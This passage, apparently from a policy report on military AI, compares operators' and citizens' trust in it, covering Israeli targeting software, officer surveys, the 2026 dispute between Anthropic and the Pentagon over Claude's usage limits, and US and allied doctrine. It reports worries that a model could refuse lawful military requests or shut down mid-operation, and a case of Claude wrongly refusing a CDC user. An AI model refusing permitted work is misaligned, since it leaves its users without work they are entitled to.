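Analysts need to know about this flaw every time they use the method. Publishing it could help civilians, who might keep their phones on to be counted, but fighters could also use the information and bring extra phones into an empty building to make it look occupied.

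The conflict is smaller when audiences need different information. For example, an internal Israeli audit found that some software for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. The table shows what each audience would need to know about such a flaw.

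| Who | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Which words the software misreads, and how often |
| Commander | Whether a proposed target depends on a conversation that the software interpreted |
| Legislator or inspector with security clearance | What the audit found, when the military learned of it and what it did |
| Public | That an audit found serious language errors, and whether the military limited the software's use |

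Only the analyst's list would tell an enemy which words to use. Legislators might still struggle to assess the audit because of what Deeks calls the double black box, but they could ask an independent expert to test the software without publishing the results.

Secrecy can also keep information from operators. Units in Kuwait never received the warning about false missiles that a Patriot unit in Jordan could have given them. *Trust in AI*, a RUSI paper (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), reports that British defence classifies data inconsistently or inaccurately and has trouble sharing it. Better sharing inside the armed forces would help operators without revealing anything new to the enemy or the public.

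Governments also choose what to keep secret. In November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Yet according to the Post, it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without the government's approval. An enemy would learn little more about how to hide from the number of wrongful strikes than from the number of targets. Publishing the number of wrongful strikes would embarrass the government, but that is a poor reason for secrecy in a democracy. Balis and O'Neill recommend that governments explain how they use AI and what safeguards they have, without giving adversaries the means to defeat it.

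### Lawful targets and the loss of restraint

A system can also be accurate, open to inspection and lawful, and still give the public more reason for concern as operators come to trust it. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, make this argument in a joint article:

1. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.
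2. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, partly from moral or practical choice and partly because they could not find or attack them all.
3. Decision-support systems make it possible to find many more.
4. Therefore, armies may cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

They call what is lost the "principle of restraint." Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, unlike the experiment with Israeli personnel that found no automation bias.

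Operators' confidence in a military AI system and the public's concern about it could grow together. Consider a hypothetical air force that strikes 50 lawful targets a year, killing four civilians per strike on average. New software makes its intelligence more precise, which halves the deaths per strike, but also finds enough targets for 5,000 strikes a year. Operators could trust the system more because each strike kills half as many civilians, while the public could become more concerned because total civilian deaths rise from 200 a year to 10,000.

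The legal rule of proportionality does not prevent this, because it applies to each attack separately. The IDF says its officers assess each strike individually. Even if they assess every one correctly, the total civilian harm may be something that neither the public nor its representatives ever accepted.

The increase in targets has a precedent. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the IDF, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that Gospel produced 100 a day. Over a year, that rate would produce 730 times as many. The Post reported that the IDF turned to Gospel after it ran low on targets early in the war. This suggests that finding targets had been a real limit.

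*İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), Anadolu's Turkish summary of an investigation by +972 and its partner Local Call, describes an exchange on the third day of the war in Gaza. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the army's chief of staff why it had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and told him to flatten buildings whether or not they were approved targets. If the report is right, leaders wanted heavy bombing before AI software supplied more targets, and might have ordered it anyway. Shereshevsky leaves open whether wars marked by such hostility would be much less destructive without these systems.

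People also set the limits on civilian deaths. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted the death of one civilian in an attack on a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, said that in the later war the army accepted about 15 for a low-level militant. The IDF says its assessments follow the law. Looser limits and faster target production multiply each other's effects, so it is hard to say how much of the destruction was due to the software.

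Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, accuses the Israeli army of using AI to make mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, the software provided a justification as well as targets. Citizens would have to examine the purpose and overall effect of a campaign, because each decision could appear sound on its own.

Others dispute that the systems were accurate or lawful. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates humanitarian law. The IDF denies that its use of these tools is unlawful. If the critics are right, Gaza is a poor example of Shereshevsky and Shany's argument,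 which concerns harm that remains even when every target is lawful.

Defenders reply that speed can save lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that removing enemy capabilities faster will make a war shorter and reduce casualties. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the IDF's claim that Gospel reduced civilian casualties, and also reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. Misztal's prediction is plausible when an enemy has a few critical weapons, but less plausible when the extra targets are low-ranking fighters whose deaths are unlikely to end the war.

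As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter proportionality standard for strikes that used decision support. The law could presume such a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or could allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The rule would also require armies to record which strikes used the software. If the Post's account is right, some Israeli intelligence reports omitted this information.

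### Officers' trust and outside oversight

Human approval, secrecy and scale can each put operators at odds with citizens, but experimental evidence suggests that the two groups also want some of the same things. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. The officers read about a large war against a peer adversary in which the Army used a new AI technology, then rated how much they trusted the technology.

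Each officer rated nine versions of the technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features:

- its platform, purpose, precision and degree of autonomy;
- how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved and how much it helped the mission;
- who regulated it and which other country had adopted it.

In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 1. The two approximate figures are calculated from the effects Lushenko reports.

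| Feature | Less trusted | More trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared by human and machine: 0.68 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level: 0.47 | 0 to 2: about 0.78 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |

The number of civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. International regulation raised trust by a little over a third of a point compared with no regulation. But US regulation scored 0.66, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score for international regulation. This is better evidence that officers value oversight than that they prefer international oversight.

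Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they did not want as much human involvement as possible. Full autonomy reduced their trust further when the AI was used for strikes. The public surveys showed similar concerns about autonomy and civilian harm.

In a Brookings commentary (2024), Lushenko reports that the sample consisted of nearly 100 senior officers who gave more than 800 ratings, and describes it as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. Collecting many ratings from each officer makes the estimates more precise without making the sample more representative. In November 2023, nearly 500 trainee officers from American universities took a similar survey. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.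 The people who will soon serve under senior officers may therefore not share their caution.

Oversight could raise officers' trust in a system for two different reasons. They may think regulators will find faults, in which case oversight gives them better grounds to rely on the system. Or they may expect oversight to protect them if something goes wrong. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame, and that international regulation may spread accountability. If protection is the reason, officers could trust a regulated system more even if it were no safer. A further experiment could test this by describing some regulators as strict and others as weak while keeping the system's accuracy the same.

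Officers and citizens also don't necessarily accept the same trade-offs. One officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. Another country's civilians would be unlikely to agree, and American voters might not either. Lushenko also cites earlier research in which different forms of regulation did not affect public support for AI. A safeguard may therefore increase officers' trust in the technology without increasing public support for it.

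An example from the French army suggests how accountability can give operators a sound reason for trust. When the army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in them. Balis and O'Neill recount that the army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. The supervisor then had a strong reason to find faults, and every successful jump gave a little evidence about the machine. No one can test a targeting system this way, but its supplier could pay a penalty for concealing faults, and an inspector could choose cases for review at random.

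### Whether human control is still enough

Balis and O'Neill argue that trust in military AI needs a broader basis than a promise of "meaningful human control", which they consider "no longer an adequate response" to public doubts because AI is spreading and improving too quickly. Missile and cyber defence already require reactions faster than a person's. Algorithms also select the information that reaches people, so whoever gives the final order may have less influence over it than they appear to.

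They propose that militaries build trust in five things instead:

- the purpose of the AI;
- the data it receives;
- the way it processes the data;
- its outputs;
- the organisation that uses it.

Overall trust in military AI has been described as the product of several components, so if any one is zero, overall trust is zero. One component is trust in the AI's purpose, which includes the willingness of society, the armed forces and individual soldiers to allow it.

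Multiplying operator trust by public trust works better as a rule for adopting a system than as a description of how soldiers think. If the public rejects a system's purpose, a democratic government has reason not to use it, however accurate it is. But a soldier could trust a statistical mechanism without knowing what the public thinks. Combining both kinds of trust into one score would hide the fact that soldiers' trust may not depend on the public's.

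Kahn agrees with much of the RUSI argument. She thinks putting a human in the loop gives a "false sense of security" and can add to the burden on people already under stress. She places more weight on testing, training and military doctrine. But she insists that people remain responsible for autonomous systems even when they don't directly control each action, just as militaries assign responsibility when a ship runs aground.

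Another reply is that human control failed in Gaza, if it did, because the army provided too little of it. Elliott thinks Lavender and Gospel could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had examined each suggestion. Missile defence is also a weak precedent for choosing people to attack, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas an army can often wait before bombing a suspected fighter's home.

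Balis and O'Neill concede that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against biased, inscrutable or badly regulated AI. Their argument is strongest as a warning that human approval is not enough, but they do not show that it is unnecessary. Both the officers in Lushenko's experiment and the public are wary of systems that act without human approval.

A government could make its promise of human approval easier to check by reporting how long reviewers spend on each target, what independent evidence they see and how often they refuse. A low refusal rate could mean either that the system was accurate or that reviewers were approving targets without checking them. To find out which, inspectors could insert known mistakes into training exercises and count how many the reviewers caught.

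## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to give up two limits on how the military could use Claude, the company's large language model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute was partly about whether commanders could rely on Claude and partly about who had the authority to restrict it, so it involved both operators' and citizens' trust.

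### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed some uses that Anthropic's commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

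That autumn the two sides began negotiating a wider deployment. The department wanted a term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the two restrictions.

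Anthropic published its refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that fully autonomous weapons needed more reliable AI than any company could yet supply. He also argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that some forms of it were legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The weapons limit therefore rested mainly on the operator's standard of reliable performance, and the surveillance limit mainly on the citizen's standard of democratic legitimacy.

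The next day, hours before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the formal letter was narrower and covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The department then ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

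### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. Anthropic put its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

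The final rulings came a month apart. The table compares Lin's order with the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length.

| | Lin, San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court, Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
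| Whether Anthropic fits | No | Yes, and its motives do not matter |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | The need for speed justified it |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The different definitions explain much of the conflict between the rulings, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But they do not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which reached far beyond military systems and were easier to see as punishment. She also relied on a memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the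 risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's petition argues the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. At the start of December, one designation was still in force and Lin had set aside the other.

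### The department's case

A commander needs to know before an operation that a tool will work throughout. If its supplier objects to some lawful missions, the commander has to wonder whether it will object to this one. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Michael learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission. He wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Reuters quotes the appeals court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

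The department's other argument is about authority. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to another company's. For example, a supplier that opposed military aid to an ally could forbid the use of its model to plan deliveries Congress had funded. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

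Lin's order describes unrebutted evidence against the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. According to that evidence, Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The appeals court relied instead on the slower influence Anthropic has through training each new version, since the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

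The department and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it in operations. If a new version wrongly refused one military request in 1,000, testers who tried 3,000 realistic requests would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one refusal. But testing would not reveal a refusal that appeared only in conditions the testers never created, however many tests they ran.

Any AI supplier could cause this problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case therefore came to depend on Anthropic's intentions. At the appeals hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

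That fear had some basis, since a company that refuses two uses on principle may later refuse a third, but the record gave stronger reasons to expect restraint. Anthropic had dropped some of its limits during the negotiations. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use its executive had questioned. The clearest case of Claude refusing a government user involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found no articulable basis for thinking that the company had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

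The department's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. People often use tools whose makers they distrust until they find a replacement, which might explain the 180-day removal period but hardly explains the attempt to agree on a new contract.

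Openly stated limits can also make a tool easier to rely on. A commander who knows that Claude cannot be used for fully autonomous attacks can plan to use something else, just as an analyst who knows that a detection model fails in fog can check its output. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. In borderline cases, the two sides might disagree about whether a weapon was fully autonomous, and a call to the company during a battle would be a poor way to settle that.

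The argument from authority is strong, but it mainly supports the department's right to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed that right and offered to help the department switch. The appeals court's majority went further for a practical reason. Contractors had built Claude into their own systems, and examining every possible use would have taken time, so Hegseth could choose "a clean break". This reasoning applies to the department's systems, but it does not justify forbidding a company that supplies the army from using Claude in its unrelated civilian business, as Hegseth's post did.

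### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

A developer is well placed to know how its model fails, but the statement gave no error rate, and reliability depends on the task. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles does not need a language model. The claim is more convincing for a general-purpose model that has to decide whether a person in a crowded street is a fighter. It will also become outdated as models improve. The restriction would have been easier to defend as a technical judgement if it had included an agreed test and a score at which it would end.

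The department could reply that the armed forces test their own weapons and should decide when one is ready. Manufacturers of ordinary equipment often state what it can safely do. An aircraft maker may refuse to certify a plane above a certain weight, but an air force could still fly it heavier in an emergency. Anthropic went further than a warning and prohibited the use. It said it would not knowingly provide a product that endangered American troops and civilians, which is a reason to refuse a sale even if the buyer accepts the risk.

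The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department wanted neither of the uses at issue. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have blocked little that the department wanted to do at the time. But the department's plans could change, and a government may object to needing a company's permission even for something it does not intend to do.

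Parnell's remark about legality seems to contradict Amodei, who argued that some mass surveillance is lawful. Amodei gave the example that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Both men could be right if Parnell meant surveillance that requires a warrant and Amodei meant analysis of data that anyone can buy. The "all lawful uses" term would permit that analysis.

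AI matters here because labour used to limit what agencies could do with such records. If an analyst needs a day to assemble one person's data into a profile, 1,000 analysts working 250 days a year can profile 250,000 people. If software needs a minute, 1,000 copies running all day can profile 1.44 million people every day. Shereshevsky and Shany make a similar argument about lawful targets, that the law allowed harm that armies lacked the means to cause. Better models would strengthen this objection to surveillance while weakening the objection that autonomous weapons are unreliable.

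### Whether a company can supply the missing limits

Even if Amodei is right that the law is out of date, that does not mean a company should write the replacement. Anthropic's terms stated limits, which is one of the requirements for democratic legitimacy, but they met few of the others. The company could not see how the department used Claude, so it had little chance of detecting a breach. It could change its terms without asking anyone, and it had already loosened them for national security customers. Citizens had not authorised the terms and could not vote to repeal them.

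A company's refusal can still help the public decide, because it can bring a contract dispute into the open and prevent one use of the company's product while legislators consider the question. A law would also address the department's main complaints. It would bind every supplier equally and come from elected representatives, and commanders would know in advance what they could not do with any model.

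Congress influenced the litigation mainly through two procurement laws it had passed years earlier. It passed the first in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had exposed military systems to attack. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary to interpret the second law, from 2018, while Congress's own words described different threats. Neither law sets rules for domestic surveillance with AI or for autonomous weapons, so neither court decided whether the military should be free to use Claude for either purpose.

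Hegseth also sent letters notifying several congressional committees of the designation, but according to Lin they did not describe what less intrusive measures he had considered, which made his decision harder for legislators to judge. On surveillance, Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress had opposed purchases of Americans' data. That opposition gives agencies a political reason for caution, but it does not bind them unless Congress passes a law.

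### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns Anthropic had. His January memorandum required an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract, so a company that signed later would need an exception to keep limits like Anthropic's.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that The Information published. His opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works, because he was criticising a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss.

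A technical layer can also affect operations very differently from a contractual limit. Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract, and the version of Claude for national security users had no monitoring system that could block a request. A layer that did block requests would restrain misuse more effectively, but it could also stop a legitimate request during an operation, which the department said it feared from Anthropic. Its effect on operations would depend heavily on whether the company or the military could adjust it.

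By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation. If she is right, suppliers would struggle to keep any limit the department dislikes, and the public could not count on them for such limits.

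### What the polls asked

Morning Consult also asked Americans about the issues in the dispute in its February survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and its March survey for ARI.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date and size | February 25, 2026; 1,976 adults | March 6–8, 2026; 2,200 adults |
| Question | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or be required to give the military full access? | Should the military implement safeguards to prevent the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight? |
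| Answers | 53% allow restrictions; 29% require full access | 43% yes, definitely; 23% yes, probably; 18% no; 16% not sure |

The first result favours Anthropic's right to set limits, although only 43 percent of Republicans agreed, compared with 58 percent of Democrats. But the choice was between company restrictions and full military access, so respondents who wanted Congress to set the limits had no obvious answer. The survey also took place before Amodei published his refusal, and only 12 percent of respondents had heard "a lot" about the dispute.

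The 66 percent in the second survey who wanted safeguards did not necessarily side with Anthropic. The question was about safeguards that the military itself would adopt, and a person could answer yes while agreeing with Hegseth that no company should impose them. It also combined surveillance and weapons in one sentence, so a respondent who wanted a safeguard against only one of them had to guess how to answer.

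ARI also asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow these uses. Forty-one percent said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 12 percent said it should require the company to allow the uses, 16 percent said it should ban the company from doing business in the United States, and 31 percent were not sure. ARI did not include the option of the military buying from another company, which both Anthropic and the department accepted in principle.

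Neither side had much public trust. In the February survey, 14 percent of respondents said they trusted the military most on decisions about AI, and another 14 percent chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first, with 22 percent.

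## How procurement and doctrine treat the two kinds of trust

The dispute over Claude centered on procurement laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. Governments have also written rules specifically for military AI, mainly for the people who build, buy and use it. These rules address operators' needs fairly well but give citizens a much smaller role.

### Who should trust what

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A traceable system is one that relevant staff understand and can audit. A reliable system has well-defined uses and is tested within them, and a governable system can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways. An operator who knows which uses the tests covered has a sound basis for judging how much to rely on the system. But the staff who understand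 and audit it all work for the Pentagon.

The department's Responsible AI strategy of June 2022 made trust the goal of the whole policy, because without it soldiers and leaders would not use AI effectively and the American people would not support its use. But the strategy's practical measures were mostly for soldiers, and included training, testing, live monitoring and a way for users to report problems.

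Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires realistic tests, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in each weapon's limits. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent case. Some defensive weapons under human supervision are exempt from these reviews. Software like Maven, which recommends targets to people, is not itself a weapon and so falls largely outside the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons," the directive's central term, a critical gap.

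Britain's Defence AI Strategy of 2022 set out to win the trust of the public, partners and the Ministry of Defence's own people. The policy published alongside it, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, accepts that some machine learning is hard to explain, so it asks for audits that satisfy the people formally responsible for a system. In November 2024 the ministry turned the policy into detailed rules for its staff, JSP 936. Teams must assess ethical risks and record evidence that a system is dependable, and each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

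NATO's six principles, from 2021, resemble the American ones and add lawfulness. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, comes closest to describing calibrated reliance. It calls on states to train everyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to understand what a system can and cannot do, so that they can judge each situation and reduce the risk of automation bias. Its transparency clause is narrower and covers only the ability of defence personnel to audit a system, though states also undertake to release appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration.

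| Text | Whose trust or understanding it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | Department staff | Subject to a January 2026 order to bring all AI guidance into line with the new strategy |
| US Responsible AI strategy (2022) | Soldiers, leaders and the public | Subject to the same order |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators | In force; President Trump set a deadline of September 3, 2026 for an update |
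| British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Users, responsible officials and, in the accompanying strategy, the public | JSP 936 has applied since November 2024; the ministry was planning a new policy in December 2025 |
| NATO principles (2021) | Allied forces | Reaffirmed in 2024; not a treaty |
| Political Declaration (2023) | People who use military AI or approve its use | Not legally binding |
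| US AI strategy (January 2026) | Mainly operators, as users | In force |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Operators and the public | In force |

### The American shift to speed

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth, who signed it, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

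Hegseth also ordered the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list that includes test and evaluation. This could mean obstacles that delay tests, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw the tests themselves as obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him on blockers of this kind: "we are blowing up these barriers". A new board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, so if Congress wants to protect a particular test, it has to write that test into law.

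Thirty days is a short time to learn how a new model fails. Testers need about 3,000 cases, or 100 a day, to be fairly sure of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. If they want the same confidence for each of five types of weather and terrain, they need 500 a day. A computer can easily run that many, but a person usually has to establish the right answer to each case first.

The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI". In the section under that name, Hegseth called for models without ideological "tuning" or suppliers' limits on lawful use, and did not mention human judgment or public support.

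Testing regained some prominence in June. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, calls for faster adoption but also for "rigorous" testing. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which is the sort of thing an operator needs to know about a system. It also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties.

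NSPM-11 rescinded the October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, including the requirement for yearly lists of high-impact AI systems. Trump ordered a replacement policy with reporting requirements but did not say who should receive the reports.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Advocacy groups had mixed reactions. Rocco welcomed the memorandum on behalf of ARI in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complained that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

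### Counting users as proof of trustworthiness

Hegseth told the department to manage "adoption rates" as "decisive variables" and to base future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Mission impact could include accuracy. But a programme manager whose budget depends on usage has a strong reason to present high usage as proof of quality, even though Hegseth did not write that a popular system is trustworthy.

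There is a sensible reason to count users. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, thinks the department has long used too little AI. If he is right, rising usage would show that the department is correcting this. If soldiers keep using a tool they are free to ignore, that is also some evidence that it helps them.

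In 2026 military personnel were not entirely free to decide whether to use AI. Hegseth required each major part of the department to choose at least three AI projects to speed up, and exercises that made little use of AI faced a budget review. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a Pentagon poster with the words "I want YOU to use AI". GenAI.mil, the department's service for giving staff access to commercial models, reached 1.5 million users in six months, equal to half of the department's three million personnel, but that figure could include people who used it only once.

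Usage can go up when reliance gets worse. In the earlier example of 100 contacts, the operator who always followed the system made more mistakes than the one who followed it only on clear contacts. A manager who counted only uses would rank the less accurate operator higher. The manager could avoid this by also recording accuracy in each set of conditions.

Nichols, who has led airmen, prefers to qualify AI on the tasks it will perform, much as the military certifies people. The results he cites from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show why a general score is not enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours. But it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

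### Treating test results as public consent

Governments confuse passing a test with public consent when they seek the public's trust and offer only their own assurance, meaning documented evidence that a system meets stated requirements. None of these texts says outright that the two are the same. In Britain's 2022 strategy, for instance, the ministry sought public trust on the basis of safe, reliable systems and its commitment to lawful and ethical use, and the ministry itself judges whether it has achieved both.

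Assurance depends on someone choosing the requirements. If a ministry requires software to identify fighters with 90 percent accuracy, a laboratory can test whether the software does. The laboratory has no authority to decide whether one wrong identification in ten is acceptable, or whether the state should rank people for attack at all.

NSPM-11 bases public trust more on hierarchy than on tests. Trump wrote that Americans' trust in the military is "rooted in an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with "our democratic process". Elections give the military its authority but don't replace oversight, and NSPM-11 creates no new report to Congress. For example, agencies can grant a temporary exception to keep a contractor whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the memorandum, but they need to report the exception only to two of the president's advisers.

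In *The Devil You Know*, Clark and McLemore (2019) treat the two kinds of trust separately. Both were serving US naval officers responding to a federal commission's question about how to make AI trusted by the public, its users, commanders and allies. They want trained operators, not vendors, to certify what a system can do. For the public, they want a "transparent and thorough administrative structure" that corrects failures and holds the right people responsible.

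Clark and McLemore propose that after an accident, investigators ask whether the AI was appropriate for the task, whether people employed it correctly, and whether it did anything unexpected. The answers could trace the accident to a commander who chose the wrong tool, an operator who used the system incorrectly, or a design flaw that testers missed. These questions would make blame fairer, but they apply mostly once a weapon is in service. Clark and McLemore do not give legislators a role in deciding whether to field it.

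### Treating public doubt as a communication problem

The 2022 American strategy presented public distrust as an obstacle to using AI. An official who sees it only that way may conclude that the department needs better publicity. NSPM-11's weakness is that it takes trust in the military largely for granted. Even where that trust exists, it is only loosely related to support for military AI.

Better information removes some doubts, as the American experiment on autonomous drones showed. But a government cannot honestly tell people that a drone makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot unless it has test results to support the claim and lets outsiders check them.

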